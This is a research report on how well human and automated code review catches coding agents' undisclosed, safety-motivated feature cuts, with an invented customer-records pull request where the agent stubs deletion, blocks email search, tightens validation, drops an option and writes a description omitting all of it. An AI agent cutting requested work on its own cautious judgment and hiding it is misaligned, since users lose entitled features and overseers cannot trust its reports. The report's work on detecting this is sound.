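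One fault was in a function that set customers' discounts. According to the comment above the function, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get 10% off. The code gave the discount only to levels above 2, so customers at level 2 didn't get it. The other fault was in the code that calculated shipping costs. The UK case lacked a `break`, the statement that ends a case, so the program continued into the next case and doubled the price.

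The researchers randomly decided which of the two faulty files each participant saw first and which last. They renamed the files so the order still looked alphabetical.

| Fault | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---:|---:|
| Discount condition too narrow | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference for the discount fault is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.011), but the difference for the missing `break` could easily be due to chance (p = 0.346). The paper describes the discount result as 64% lower odds of detection, but the probability of finding the fault fell by only about 41%.

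The discount fault resembles tightened validation because its condition is slightly too narrow and turns away people who qualify. It was probably easier to catch than the name check in the invented customer-records pull request, since the comment above the discount function stated the correct rule, while nothing in the customer-records project states that O'Brien is a valid name.

Most participants were unaware that a fault's position affected their chance of finding it. When asked, 73% said position had made no difference for the discount fault, and 76% said the same for the missing `break`. But on average they had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1.

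Participants decided when to stop, so the experiment doesn't show what a deadline would do. Those who took longer were not significantly more likely to find either fault, after the researchers accounted for position and experience. But the researchers excluded anyone who left no comments and finished in under ten minutes, so the most hurried reviewers are missing from the results. People may also take longer because they are struggling with the code. In Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues' checklist experiment, the slowest group did not find significantly more faults.

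*First Come First Served* also examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects. Files near the top received more comments, even after the researchers accounted for the number of changed lines and whether the file was a test. Test files received fewer comments than other files and tend to come late in alphabetical order. In the invented pull request, the deleted test for email search is one of the best clues to what the agent removed, but it could be in one of the last files a reviewer opens.

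### File order and size in real projects

A team at the University of Saskatchewan has followed up this work with two papers, a survey and a study of project histories. The papers share some background text and appear to draw on the same 182 open-source projects, but they report different data.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) surveyed 1,355 developers for *Breaking the Alphabet*. Only 10.2% thought alphabetical file order was the best way to present a change, and 63.9% worried that it might make them miss bugs. These opinions may differ from those in the experiment because the survey asked about file order in general, while people in the experiment judged a review they had just finished.

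Reviewers don't always go through files in the order listed. *Breaking the Alphabet* cites an analysis of more than 23,000 pull requests in which 44.6% had comments in non-alphabetical order. The effect of a file's position could be weaker when reviewers choose their own order. The experiment's code also had few links between distant files, so participants had little reason to jump between them.

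In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) examined 330,343 pull requests from project histories, each changing more than one file. They counted a file as having a latent bug if it was later involved in a bug fix. By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth position had latent bugs.

That difference is small, and position may not explain all of it. Only pull requests with at least 30 files have a thirtieth file, so the comparison also involves larger changes. A later bug fix may also be unrelated to what the reviewer saw. A feature cut would count only if somebody noticed and repaired it, so the measure probably misses many cuts.

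With each additional file in a pull request, the odds that any given file received a comment fell by about 8.7%. If that rate held throughout, adding ten files would lower the odds by about 60%. But files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. Reviewers may comment most on code that is already difficult or controversial, and they can read a file carefully without commenting.

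Pull requests with about ten files had the lowest rate of latent bugs, and both very small and very large ones had higher rates. The paper suggests a tiny change may not give the reviewer enough context. For example, if an agent submits the CSV writer in one pull request and the customer page in another, a reviewer could approve each without noticing that nothing connects them. These are only associations, though, and teams may make small changes in the files that break most often.

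Some scope cuts could be especially hard to catch in large changes. *First Come First Served* describes an experiment by Baum and colleagues in which working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind during a task, was associated with finding delocalised defects but only weakly with finding other kinds. A reader can recognise a delocalised defect only by combining information from different places.

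The missing download link is a fault of this kind. The reviewer has to remember that the issue asked for a link, that `download_csv` produces the file, and that no route leads to it. The reviewer has less to remember with the stubbed delete function, because its name and the code that refuses the deletion are a few lines apart.

### Complex code and the AI label

Reviewers might approve an agent's code too easily because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output without checking it enough. Labeling the code as AI-written could make this bias worse, or make reviewers more cautious.

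Rahman and colleagues describe three experiments on such labels in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, their survey of 239 practitioners. In the largest, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but they accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

The other two experiments had few participants, all of them students. Huang and colleagues found that 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when told that a machine had written them, but the machine was an automated repair tool that predates current language models. Tang and colleagues had 28 students check and repair AI-written code. Those who knew that an AI had written it put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better on some measures.

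These results give little reason to think that a reviewer will approve a cut just because an agent made it. Knowing that an agent wrote the code may not help the reviewer catch the cut either. The result for complexity is more worrying, because a hurried reviewer has less time to work through difficult code. None of the three summaries mentions a time limit, so we can only guess whether haste makes the effect stronger.

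Automation bias could also arise when AI helps with the review. Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* that reviewers in an earlier study raised more minor issues with AI assistance, but no additional serious ones. The paper suggests that the assistance may draw attention to the easier problems. A reviewer with ten minutes could spend most of them on an assistant's comments about naming and formatting without ever trying the delete button.

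### Pressure to review faster

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) studied how developers experience this pressure at a large multinational software company. They interviewed 24 people, most of them with heavy review loads, and then surveyed 2,590 others in July and August 2026. Each respondent saw only some of the questions.

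The table's first column of figures shows the share of respondents who had the problem at least half the time. The other two show the shares who said it had become more or less common since developers began writing code with AI. The remaining respondents reported no change.

| Problem | At least half the time | More common | Less common |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
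| I felt pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| My review was less thorough than I wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |

Newman and colleagues distinguish two kinds of strain on reviewers' attention. The first occurs within a pull request that is so large that the reviewer struggles to understand the whole change, and the second occurs between pull requests when they arrive faster than anyone can review them. All 24 interviewees described trouble keeping up. In the survey, 56% said keeping up had become harder and 22% said it had become easier.

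Some of the pressure comes from colleagues and managers. One interviewee said of people who submit code that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Others described targets for merged pull requests, or managers who expected AI to speed up the work without allowing time for review. More than half of respondents found reviewing more draining than before and had less patience for it.

A tired or hurried reviewer is more likely to skim, but most survey respondents (56%) said they now put more effort into checking that a pull request solves the right problem, while 15% disagreed. Reviewers who check this go back to the issue, where they could notice that the email is missing from the pull request. Respondents also said that descriptions now leave out necessary context less often.

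Neither habit is certain to help reviewers catch smaller cuts. Most respondents (71%) said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent. A reviewer who focuses on whether the CSV export is well designed could easily miss three new lines in the search function. A fuller description may also make reviewers feel they know enough, even if it doesn't mention what the agent removed.

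Respondents who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not, perhaps because people with the longest review queues are the most likely to try it. Still, 78% of those asked thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and only 4% thought it had made them worse.

The figures come from a single company, where only about 9% of those invited took part, and people who were struggling may have been more likely to respond. They also rely on respondents' memories of how they reviewed code before AI. The survey is good evidence that many developers feel rushed, but it doesn't measure how many faults they miss as a result.

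### How many agent pull requests people review

Some agent pull requests may get no human attention. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent pull requests from popular projects in the public AIDev collection. The table shows who took part in the recorded reviews.

| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share of all |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| AI agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% |
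| People and AI agents | 4,034 | 12.0% |
| People only | 1,316 | 3.9% |

People took part in only 15.9% of cases. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), summarising the study in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, report that these people were often steering or supervising the agent rather than reviewing independently.

The real level of human attention is probably higher than 15.9% because, as noted in the study, maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment. Missing reviews also predate coding agents. In the 2022 paper *First Come First Served*, only about 12% of 219,476 pull requests had any review comment from a person. The two figures count different things, since someone can approve a change without commenting, but they show that sparse review records are normal in open-source projects.

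Organisations that develop AI seem to review far more of their code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public projects from 224 such organisations. It counted a pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author had submitted a formal review. About 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI were reviewed. The rate was typically lower for those with traces of AI, by a median of 8.1 percentage points.

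That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people account for most of it. The paper also identifies a group it calls fleet operators, apparently people who run many agents at once. Fewer than 30% of their pull requests had a human review, but their review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written pull requests. These contributors may already have often merged their own work, and agents then gave them much more of it to merge.

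The gap between 15.9% and roughly 70% probably has more to do with the projects than with AI. The first study covers pull requests that agents submitted to popular projects of all kinds. The second covers organisations with their own staff, and includes pull requests that people wrote with some help from AI. A team that requires approval from a second person will be closer to 70%, however good or bad its reviews are.

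In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used a mid-sized software company's internal records to follow 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company had nearly reached that goal by April 2026, when about 90% of its pull requests were labeled as AI-written.

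Each reviewer also handled roughly twice as many pull requests, and the additional ones were larger than before. Within months of the announcement, automated reviewers were covering more pull requests than people were. When people did review a change, they increasingly approved it without comment.

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully. Two of the measures used by He and colleagues showed no sign of falling quality. Developers did not undo more merged changes than before, and the rate of fixes after merging stayed flat. This is the best evidence against the view that hurried review lets through many more faults.

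The rate of fixes is weaker evidence about feature cuts. If staff found they could no longer search by email address, the team would be unlikely to undo the whole pull request, because that would also remove the working CSV export. The team might restore the search months later as part of other work, or never learn why staff had stopped using it. The rate of fixes could therefore stay steady while the number of small losses grows.

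### What reviewers do with the ones they read

Reviewers say they are more suspicious of AI-written code. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 64.9% of respondents initially trusted an AI-written pull request less than a human-written one, and 61.1% wanted more evidence before approving it. Respondents also gave running the code a higher priority.

One question in that survey asked what respondents would usually do if part of a change was probably right but they couldn't verify it in the time available.

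| Usual response | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---:|---:|
| Block the change until someone resolves the doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Ask for specific evidence before approving | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| Approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

If reviewers behave as they say, time pressure should lead to more blocked agent pull requests and fewer careless approvals. But the question applies only to reviewers who already have a doubt. A reviewer who mistakes the early exit in the search function for a sensible privacy measure has no doubt, and will approve it however strict they are about uncertainty.

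For code with complicated logic, respondents reported using an average of 3.03 checking methods on human-written changes and 2.90 on AI-written ones, a difference that could be due to chance. On AI-written changes, more of them ran or inspected tests (65.0% versus 52.1%) or rewrote part of the logic themselves (20.5% versus 11.1%), and fewer asked for clarification or worked through the code in their heads.

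The tests in the invented pull request all pass, so running them would not expose most of the cuts. Rewriting the logic might, because a reviewer writing their own name check would have to decide which names to accept, and could then notice that the agent's version rejects O'Brien. But rewriting is slow, which may be why only a fifth of respondents do it.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* appears to report other questions from the same survey, since it has the same authors and the same number of respondents and countries, so it doesn't count as independent support. Its respondents were more willing to review an AI-written pull request if it had a limited scope, a clear reason, evidence of testing and a responsible person behind it. An agent's pull request with a tidy description and passing tests could meet most of those conditions and still contain a cut.

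Longer discussions also don't clearly show that reviewers read more closely. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that when people reviewed AI-written code, the discussion lasted 11.8% more rounds than in reviews of human-written code, an increase of about a fifth of a round over the baseline of 1.76. Agents may account for much of this increase, since in two-thirds of the conversations about AI-written code, an agent continued the discussion after the person's first round of review.

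GitHub's ten-minute review guide, by contrast, claims that reviewers feel better about approving agent code. *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the study behind this claim, used an emotion classifier, a program that assigns text to categories such as anger and joy, rather than asking reviewers how they felt. The classifier was run on human comments from a set of 3,858 pull requests in Python projects.

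Most comments were neutral, whether a person or an agent had written the code. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral or joyful than comments on people's work, and less often contained anger, disgust, fear or surprise. But they also contained more sadness, so the results don't consistently suggest that reviewers were happier with agents' work. The emotion classifier was trained on general English and may misclassify technical remarks. Reviewers may also express less anger at agents because they see little point in getting angry with a program.

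Huang and colleagues also found that agents duplicated existing code more than people did, with an average similarity score of 0.29 compared with 0.15. They suggest that plausible code may make reviewers less vigilant. The study doesn't test this, because the duplication score came from a single project and the emotion scores from many, and no one checked whether the reviewers had noticed the duplicated code. GitHub's claim is therefore stronger than the evidence supports, which shows only that people use milder language about agents' pull requests.

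### Whether suspicion makes up for volume

Reviewers can become more suspicious and still catch fewer cuts, because they have to read a pull request before their suspicion can do any good. The share of cuts that people catch is roughly

share caught = share of pull requests read × catch rate among those read

Suppose a team reads 80% of its pull requests and catches half the cuts in them, or 40% of all cuts. If volume grows until the team reads only 60%, it has to catch two-thirds of the cuts in those pull requests to still catch 40% overall. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that cuts are equally common in unread pull requests. They may be more common there if people skip changes that look safe.

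The evidence on how thoroughly reviewers read pull requests is mixed but mostly unfavourable. Formal review remains common in organisations that develop AI, but it is declining as they automate more of their work. At the company that He and colleagues studied, each person reviewed more pull requests and commented less on them. A third of Newman and colleagues' respondents regularly reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to.

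Evidence that suspicion raises the catch rate is weaker. Both surveys relied on self-report, and people may overestimate how careful they are. Singh and colleagues measured actual decisions and found no benefit from telling developers that AI had written the code. But their participants judged single revisions, and a reviewer who has dealt with agents' failures for months may be more alert than someone who has just read that AI wrote the code.

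The surveys and the project records could also both be right. Reviewers may examine some agent pull requests more strictly than they would a colleague's work, and approve others with little scrutiny because the queue is too long. A safety-motivated cut would then be most likely to get through review in a pull request that looks routine and cautious, because a busy reviewer has the least reason to check it closely.

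The file-order experiment gives a rough idea of how much reviewers can miss through inattention alone. Detection of an overly narrow condition fell from 61% to 36% when its file came last, even though the correct rule was written directly above it and the reviewers were not rushed. A hurried reviewer would probably do worse on a cut with no written rule to compare it with, but how much worse is unknown.

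## Which checks can software run before the reviewer starts?

Software can run at least five useful checks on a pull request before anyone reads it. In the invented customer-records pull request, two of them would reliably expose cuts. A list of command options would show that `--include-archived` is missing, and the old tests would show that email search no longer works. Whether software finds the other three edits depends on which phrases and inputs the team has collected. None of the five checks would detect the email that the pull request leaves out, because they don't compare the pull request with the issue.

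### Searching for the wording of unfinished code

The simplest check is a text search. A script searches the diff's added lines for phrases from a list and prints each match with its file and line number.

Ready-made rules cover the most common wording. Astral's *line-contains-todo (FIX002)*, for example, flags Python comments that contain "TODO". It would flag nothing in the invented pull request, because the stub returns "Deletion is not available" and the placeholder comment reads "enable after privacy review".

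A team could add those phrases to the list, along with cautious wording such as "avoid exposing", which appears in the comment above the early exit. Each new phrase brings more false alarms, since a shop's code may legitimately show customers a message that a product is not available. The search also finds only the cuts that an agent has described in a comment or message, so it misses the stricter name check, which has neither.

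### Listing what users can reach

For the second check, software lists every route, command, option and exported function (one that other code can call) in the old and new versions of the project, then compares the lists. Anything that appears only in the old list has been removed or renamed.

Azure CLI, Microsoft's command-line tool for its cloud services, has this kind of comparison for files that describe each module's commands in two versions. It labels each difference with a rule number and whether it would break existing use. Rule *1007* covers a removed parameter, the same fault as the lost archive option. According to *Azure CLI Breaking Change Pre-Announcement* (ychenu, 2025), a tool in the pull-request pipeline also automatically rejects breaking changes outside two set periods a year.

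ychenu also counts "adding additional verifications" as a breaking change, which would cover the stricter name check. But a list of commands and options would not show it, because the function has the same name and parameter as before. Some comparisons go further. The rule names that pkg.go.dev, a documentation site for the Go programming language, gives for one tool include "request-parameter-pattern-added". Such a rule could catch the name check if the service published its pattern for names in a formal description of its interface, but the invented service has the pattern only inside the function.

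The list would also miss an option that the command still accepts but ignores, much as Wynter's deletion check missed behaviour removed from inside a file.

*Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers* (Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compared the code before and after Python pull requests from the AIDev collection, looking for 17 patterns that could break other code, such as a removed function or a changed parameter. It found at least one in 3.45% of 23,333 file changes by agents and in 7.40% of 36,991 by people.

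Agents had a higher rate of potential breaks than people in maintenance work, reversing the earlier order. The rate for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) was 6.72% for agents and 4.36% for people. For routine chores it was 9.35% and 4.95%. Some of these potential breaks affect functions that nothing else uses, but the rates are still a reason to run the comparison when the request is to tidy something. The invented issue asked the agent to tidy the delete code, though the comparison would not show the resulting stub because its name and parameters are unchanged.

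### Running the old tests on the new code

An agent can delete or rewrite a test that its change would fail. Software can detect this by restoring the test files from before the pull request and running them against the new code. Each failure shows a change in behaviour. Some of those changes will be wanted, so someone has to compare the failures with the request.

In the invented pull request, this check restores the deleted test for email search, which then fails. It exposes nothing else because the other old tests are still in the project and already pass.

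Software can write new tests where the existing ones cover too little. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for tests that pass on the old code and fail on the proposed change. In its more successful version, a language model works out what the change is for and lists ways it could go wrong. The system plants each of those faults in the old code, writes tests that detect them, and then runs the tests on the real change.

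This method produced at least one such test for 7.9% of the changes. When the system wrote tests from the old code alone, it did so for 1.6% or 3.6% of the changes, depending on how it generated them.

A failing test doesn't prove that the code is wrong, because the change in behaviour may be intended. Becker and colleagues asked engineers whether this was the case for 41 possible faults. Eight were real faults, and four of those would have caused serious failures. Engineers said that dismissing a false alarm took only a few minutes. The system concentrated on changes that looked risky, so the share of real faults could be lower among other changes.

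Asking whether a change was intended is useful for agent pull requests too, but the person to ask is whoever wrote the issue, because an agent that cut email search on purpose would confirm that it meant to.

### Replaying the same inputs through both versions

In the fourth check, software records real requests to the service, sends each one to both versions and compares the answers.

Tools that compare old and new code on the same inputs predate coding agents. Twitter's *Diffy* (2015) sends every request to one copy of the new code and two copies of the old. Answers can differ for harmless reasons, such as a timestamp, so Diffy ignores a difference if the two old copies disagree about as often as the old and new ones do. GitHub's *Scientist* (2015) runs the old and new code in the live program, records any mismatch, and returns the old code's answer, so users see no change.

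Twitter claims that similar answers show the new version is free of such faults only when the comparison uses a "sufficiently large and diverse set of requests". In the name check, if the recording has no names like Zoë or O'Brien, both versions will accept every name in it. An overly strict check mostly rejects unusual input, which a short recording is least likely to contain.

A recording of requests to a service like the invented example would contain customers' details, so the company would have to keep it on its own server or use made-up customers. When the requests are replayed, each version of the service would also need its own copy of the database, because a deletion in one would otherwise affect the other.

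Software can also generate the inputs. *Behavioral Regression Detection for Pull Requests via Structured Oracles* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes ORION, a tool that does this for Python projects. A language model summarises the purpose of the pull request, then lists which behaviour should change and which should stay the same for each important function that changed. ORION turns the lists into tests and runs them on both versions of the code. Fixed rules settle the clear cases, and the model answers a set of yes-or-no questions about the rest.

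One of their examples closely resembles tightened validation. A change to the video downloader yt-dlp was supposed to skip broken Vimeo links in Patreon posts. The new check couldn't handle the special form in which yt-dlp passed Vimeo links, so it rejected working ones too. ORION had listed "Posts with working vimeo embeds should extract successfully as before", and a test of that behaviour passed on the old code and failed on the new.

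Fu and colleagues tested ORION on 154 real pull requests, half of which had broken something. Using the better of two language models, ORION flagged 49 of the 77 harmful ones (64%). Only 13 of the 154 contained any of five structural warning signs, such as a removed parameter or a changed default. A check based on a list of functions and options would therefore have missed most of the harmful changes.

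ORION also raised many false alarms. Its published precision implies that it flagged 34 of the 77 harmless pull requests, although a few of those may contain undiscovered faults. At these rates, if one pull request in 20 broke something, ORION would raise about 13 false alarms for every real catch. Fu and colleagues recommend using the tool to advise developers, not to block changes. It takes about 15 minutes per pull request.

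Most differences in behaviour are probably intended. *DiffTestGen* (2026) used a language model to classify the differences its tool had found in 70 pull requests. The model labelled seven as harmful, and the researchers confirmed five of them.

The classifier comes from an earlier tool, *Testora* (2025), which uses the pull request's text to determine whether a difference was intended. This could be a serious weakness for safety-motivated cuts. The invented description includes the claim that the change "strengthens the handling of personal data", so a model could classify the blocked email search as intended. ORION also takes the purpose from the title and description. Giving these tools the issue as well should help, since the issue contains no request for stronger handling of personal data.

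### Comparing the description with the diff

The last of the five checks looks for claims in the description that the diff doesn't support, and for changes that the description leaves out. Gong and colleagues used a cheap version of this check to arrive at their 1.7% rate of serious mismatches. Their score combines the three comparisons described earlier, of length, file types and type of task, into a number from 0 to 1:

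score = 0.3 × length match + 0.4 × file-type match + 0.3 × task-type match

Pull requests that scored below 0.61 counted as highly inconsistent. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

The annotators also found placeholder or incomplete descriptions in 18.8% of the mismatched pull requests. These were generic text in the description, not stubs in the code. Descriptions that left out significant changes are the closest match to an undisclosed cut, and they were the most common type of mismatch in refactoring pull requests, at 40.5%.

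Highly inconsistent pull requests took an average of 55.8 hours to merge, compared with 16.0 hours for the others. The first average covers only 115 pull requests, because developers merged 28.3% of the inconsistent ones, compared with 80.0% of the rest. The difference in merge time, which Gong and colleagues describe as about 40 wasted hours per pull request, is waiting time rather than work. The inconsistent pull requests received slightly fewer reviews and comments.

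*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* reports a more favourable result for agents' descriptions. It covers 24,014 merged pull requests by agents and 5,081 by people. The study used CodeBERT, a language model trained on code, to convert each pull request's description and changed lines into two lists of numbers, then measured how similar the lists were. On a scale that usually runs from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people.

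The two results are compatible. An average of 0.94 would hardly change if 1.7% of descriptions were badly wrong, and the second study left out unmerged pull requests, which include most of the inconsistent ones Gong and colleagues found.

Closeness in meaning also mainly reflects topic. A description of customer export will resemble code for customer export even if the export lacks two columns. The lowest CodeBERT score for any agent pull request was 0.72, which suggests that the measure barely separates good descriptions from bad ones. Gong and colleagues tried a similar method with another model, which labelled 60% of the pull requests as inconsistent. In the sample they had checked by hand, only about 8% of its warnings were right.

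Neither method would be likely to flag the invented description. A more useful comparison for feature cuts would take each deleted test and lost option found by the other checks and flag any that the description doesn't mention. Neither study tested this comparison.

### The five checks on the invented pull request

The table shows whether each check would expose each edit, and why. The last column assumes that the software compares the description with deleted tests and lost options, and that a language model compares the description's claims with the code.

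| Edit | Wording search | List of routes, commands and options | Old tests | Recorded inputs | Description and diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stub | Only if the phrase list includes "not available" | No: same name and parameter | No: no old test covers deletion | Only if the recording includes a deletion | Probably: the code refuses what the description "simplifies" |
| Early exit | Only if the phrase list includes "avoid exposing" | No: search still accepts a query | Yes: the deleted test fails | Only if the recording includes a search by email address | Yes: the description omits the deleted test |
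| Tightened validation | No: no comment or message | No: the pattern is inside the function | No: no old test uses such a name | Only if the recording includes a name such as Zoë | Probably not: no test or option is missing |
| Missing option | No: no comment or message | Yes: the option is only in the old list | No: no old test uses the option | Only if the recording includes a command with the option | Yes: the description omits the lost option |
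| Placeholder comment | Only if the phrase list includes "enable after" | Indirectly: there is a new function but no new route | No: the old tests predate the feature | No: the old version had no download | Probably not: the pull request does add some CSV export |

Replaying recorded inputs on both versions could expose four of the five edits, more than any other check, but only if the right inputs were recorded. It would also reveal an archive option that the command accepts but ignores, because the two versions would export different files.

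The placeholder comment is hard to catch because it stands in for a new feature. The old version had no download link, so comparing the versions reveals little. The missing email was also a new feature, and its omission doesn't even leave a comment. Software can find either omission reliably only if it has the issue's requirements to check against.

### Why an AI reviewer needs the issue

A language model can read the issue and look for the code that implements each part. If it receives only the pull request, it has much the same difficulty as a person reading only the diff. Fu and colleagues gave Claude Code the title, description, diff and comments for their 154 pull requests. It flagged 32 of the 77 harmful ones (42%), and OpenAI's Codex flagged 14 (18%).

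*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) argues that AI review without an outside reference is circular, because the reviewer can only check the code against itself. Zietsman tested this in three small experiments. Each experiment used five Python functions, each with one planted bug, and every model reviewed each function five times without a specification.

In the first experiment, the bugs were textbook mistakes such as a wrong rule for leap years, and Claude caught all of them every time. In the second, the five bugs broke the conventions of a particular field. Claude caught three of these bugs in all five runs and a fourth in four of the runs. It never caught the fifth, an incorrect way of estimating interest rates between two known points.

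The third experiment used four AI reviewers and rules from fields such as aviation and medicine. Detection again ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the rule and the model. All four reviewers missed a medical-coding rule in all 20 runs. Another function swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught this every time, but Claude described the swapped figures as correct in all five runs.

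An accident in the second experiment supports the case for an outside reference. In the first attempt at it, the text describing each function stated the convention that the code broke, so Claude could compare the two. Zietsman had to remove those statements to test Claude without them.

The samples are tiny, and Zietsman chose the bugs to test the argument. Executable specifications (examples of correct behaviour that software can run as tests) caught every bug, but Zietsman had written them for those exact bugs, an advantage no working team would have.

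A model is even less likely to know one company's rule on whether staff may search by email address than a published medical rule. An AI reviewer that sees only the new search function could find it sensible. It needs the issue to spot missing work, and a record of the old behaviour, such as the old tests, to spot losses that aren't described in the issue.

A model that has the request can still misjudge whether the code meets it. Zietsman cites work by Jin and Chen in which language models often judged that correct code failed to meet its written requirements, and more elaborate prompts made this worse. So when a model reviewer objects that something is missing, that objection also needs checking.

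An AI reviewer that has the same safety instruction as the coding agent may approve the agent's scope reduction. This is an inference that neither Zietsman nor Fu and colleagues tested. In the invented project, both systems could read "Handle personal data safely" in the instruction file. If the agent blocked searches by email address because of that line, the reviewer could praise the block for the same reason. The risk seems greatest when both use the same model. A different model might help, as Gemini did with the fuel reserves, but all four models failed on the medical rule.

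A team could run the AI reviewer twice, once with the safety instruction and once without, and check any edit where the two reviews disagree. Without the instruction, the reviewer would also flag cuts that the rule requires, so someone who knows the rule's purpose would have to decide those cases.

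## What should the checklist ask, and how can a team measure what it catches?

A checklist for safety-motivated cuts should have the reviewer read the request first, then account for each behaviour it called for, each behaviour the change might have broken, and each new restriction. The six questions below are an untested proposal based on the evidence so far. A team can measure what the questions catch by planting cuts in real pull requests, but a reliable result takes more reviews than a small team can easily do.

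### Six questions

The reviewer answers question 1 before opening the diff or reading the agent's description.

1. What did the request ask for? List each behaviour separately, in the words of the issue or task.
2. Where can a user find each of those behaviours? Start where the user would start, and note the page, command or message that shows it working.
3. Which existing tests did the pull request delete, skip or rewrite? Next to each one, note the behaviour it used to check.
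4. What worked before that no longer works? For each function, command or input check that changed, try something the old version handled and note the result.
5. Which line of the request, or which threat, does each new restriction answer? A restriction is any edit that makes the program refuse, skip or withhold something.
6. What does the description leave out? Compare it with the answers to questions 2 to 5.

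In the invented customer-records pull request, question 2 would lead a reviewer to the missing email and the download that staff cannot reach. Question 3 would lead to the blocked email search, and question 4 to the delete function and the lost archive option. The reviewer is least certain to catch the problem with the name check, because that requires thinking to try a name like Zoë. The example shaped the questions, so the fact that they cover its faults is not evidence that they work. Braz and colleagues also fitted a short checklist to the faults in their experiment, and it did not significantly improve detection.

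Questions 1 and 2 are mainly for finding missing work. For cuts visible in the diff, a single clear instruction might work as well as the whole list. A team that will accept only one line could use "Has anything stopped working, or failed to appear, that nobody agreed to drop?"

### Why this order and this length

Most research on checklist design comes from aviation and medicine. *Medical physics practice guideline 4.b* (Conroy, Faught and colleagues, 2023) draws on both fields to advise hospital physicists on safety checklists. It recommends that items follow the order of the work, with the most critical ones first where the work allows it. A code review checklist can do both by starting with reading the request, which is a natural first step and gives the reviewer the best chance of noticing missing work.

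The question about tests comes third because a deleted test can tell the reviewer which old behaviour to try in question 4.

The pull request description comes last, in question 6, because a reviewer who reads it first may look only for what it mentions. By then, the reviewer has a list of losses to compare it with. The reviewer has to check for false claims as well as omissions, since agents' descriptions go wrong in different ways. Gong and colleagues classified pull requests whose descriptions did not match their code changes. Of those from GitHub Copilot, 74.0% claimed changes that the agent had not made. Those from Cursor most often left out significant changes (52.8%).

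Gong and colleagues suggest three quicker checks that don't require reading the diff closely: whether the diff is empty, whether the description is too brief for the amount of code, and whether the description contains leftover template text. These checks would probably not expose the invented pull request, although its one-sentence description might seem short.

Most of the support for short checklists comes from expert advice. Braz and colleagues report that earlier work recommends at most one page, and Brykczynski, who surveyed checklists for software inspection, suggests that people are less likely to read through a long list. All the informants in *Implementation of checklists in health care; learning from high-reliability organisations* (2011) thought it was crucial to limit length. One warned that gradual additions can produce "a long and useless checklist".

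Conroy and colleagues suggest considering a break or a new section after at most ten items. They also warn of "checklist fatigue" when people have too many lists to complete, and recommend reviewing lists regularly, including whether they are still needed. A team that adds a seventh question after an incident should therefore check whether any of the other six has stopped being useful.

Each of the six questions needs a written answer rather than a tick. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues cite advice that every item should require a specific answer and state where it applies, such as "for each method", so that reviewers don't have to hold large amounts of code in their heads. Conroy and colleagues recommend writing down the actual value where possible, because this helps the checker notice when it is outside the limits.

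People can give even a specific answer out of habit. According to *Human factors of flight-deck checklists*, a report for NASA, accident investigations often cite the misuse or non-use of checklists as a cause or contributing factor. Before Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 crashed on take-off in 1988, one pilot called "flaps" and another replied with the correct setting, but the crew had not extended the flaps. US investigators found that the reply came in less than a second, too quickly for a proper check. An answer like "searching for ann@example.com returns nothing" is harder to give out of habit because it changes with each pull request.

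The coding agent should not fill in the answers. Conroy and colleagues write that checks meant to catch errors work best when the person who did the original task is not involved. Software can still prepare the lists of changed tests and lost options. The guideline allows this kind of automation but warns that it can introduce its own errors.

A team may not want to use the checklist on every agent pull request. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* suggests that pull requests with many deletions or a wide scope may warrant closer review, but says this needs further research. Selecting pull requests by deletions alone would miss some cuts, such as an early exit added without deleting any lines. A team could instead use the full checklist whenever a pull request changes existing behaviour or the project has a broadly worded safety instruction.

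### Deciding whether a restriction should stay

A reviewer who finds a restriction can accept it if someone asked for it or if it protects against a threat that someone can state. In either case, the pull request description must disclose it.

If the restriction is justified but undisclosed, the reviewer asks for a sentence disclosing it in the description, then approves the pull request. If it is not justified, the reviewer asks for the old behaviour back or for an explicit decision, recorded in the pull request, by the feature's owner (the person responsible for what the feature does). The same applies to requested work that the agent left out.

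To state a threat, someone has to explain who could do what harm, and how the code would let them. "A stranger could type addresses into our public search page and learn who our customers are" meets that standard if the page is public, but "This protects personal data" does not. The restriction also has to prevent the harm without blocking much legitimate use.

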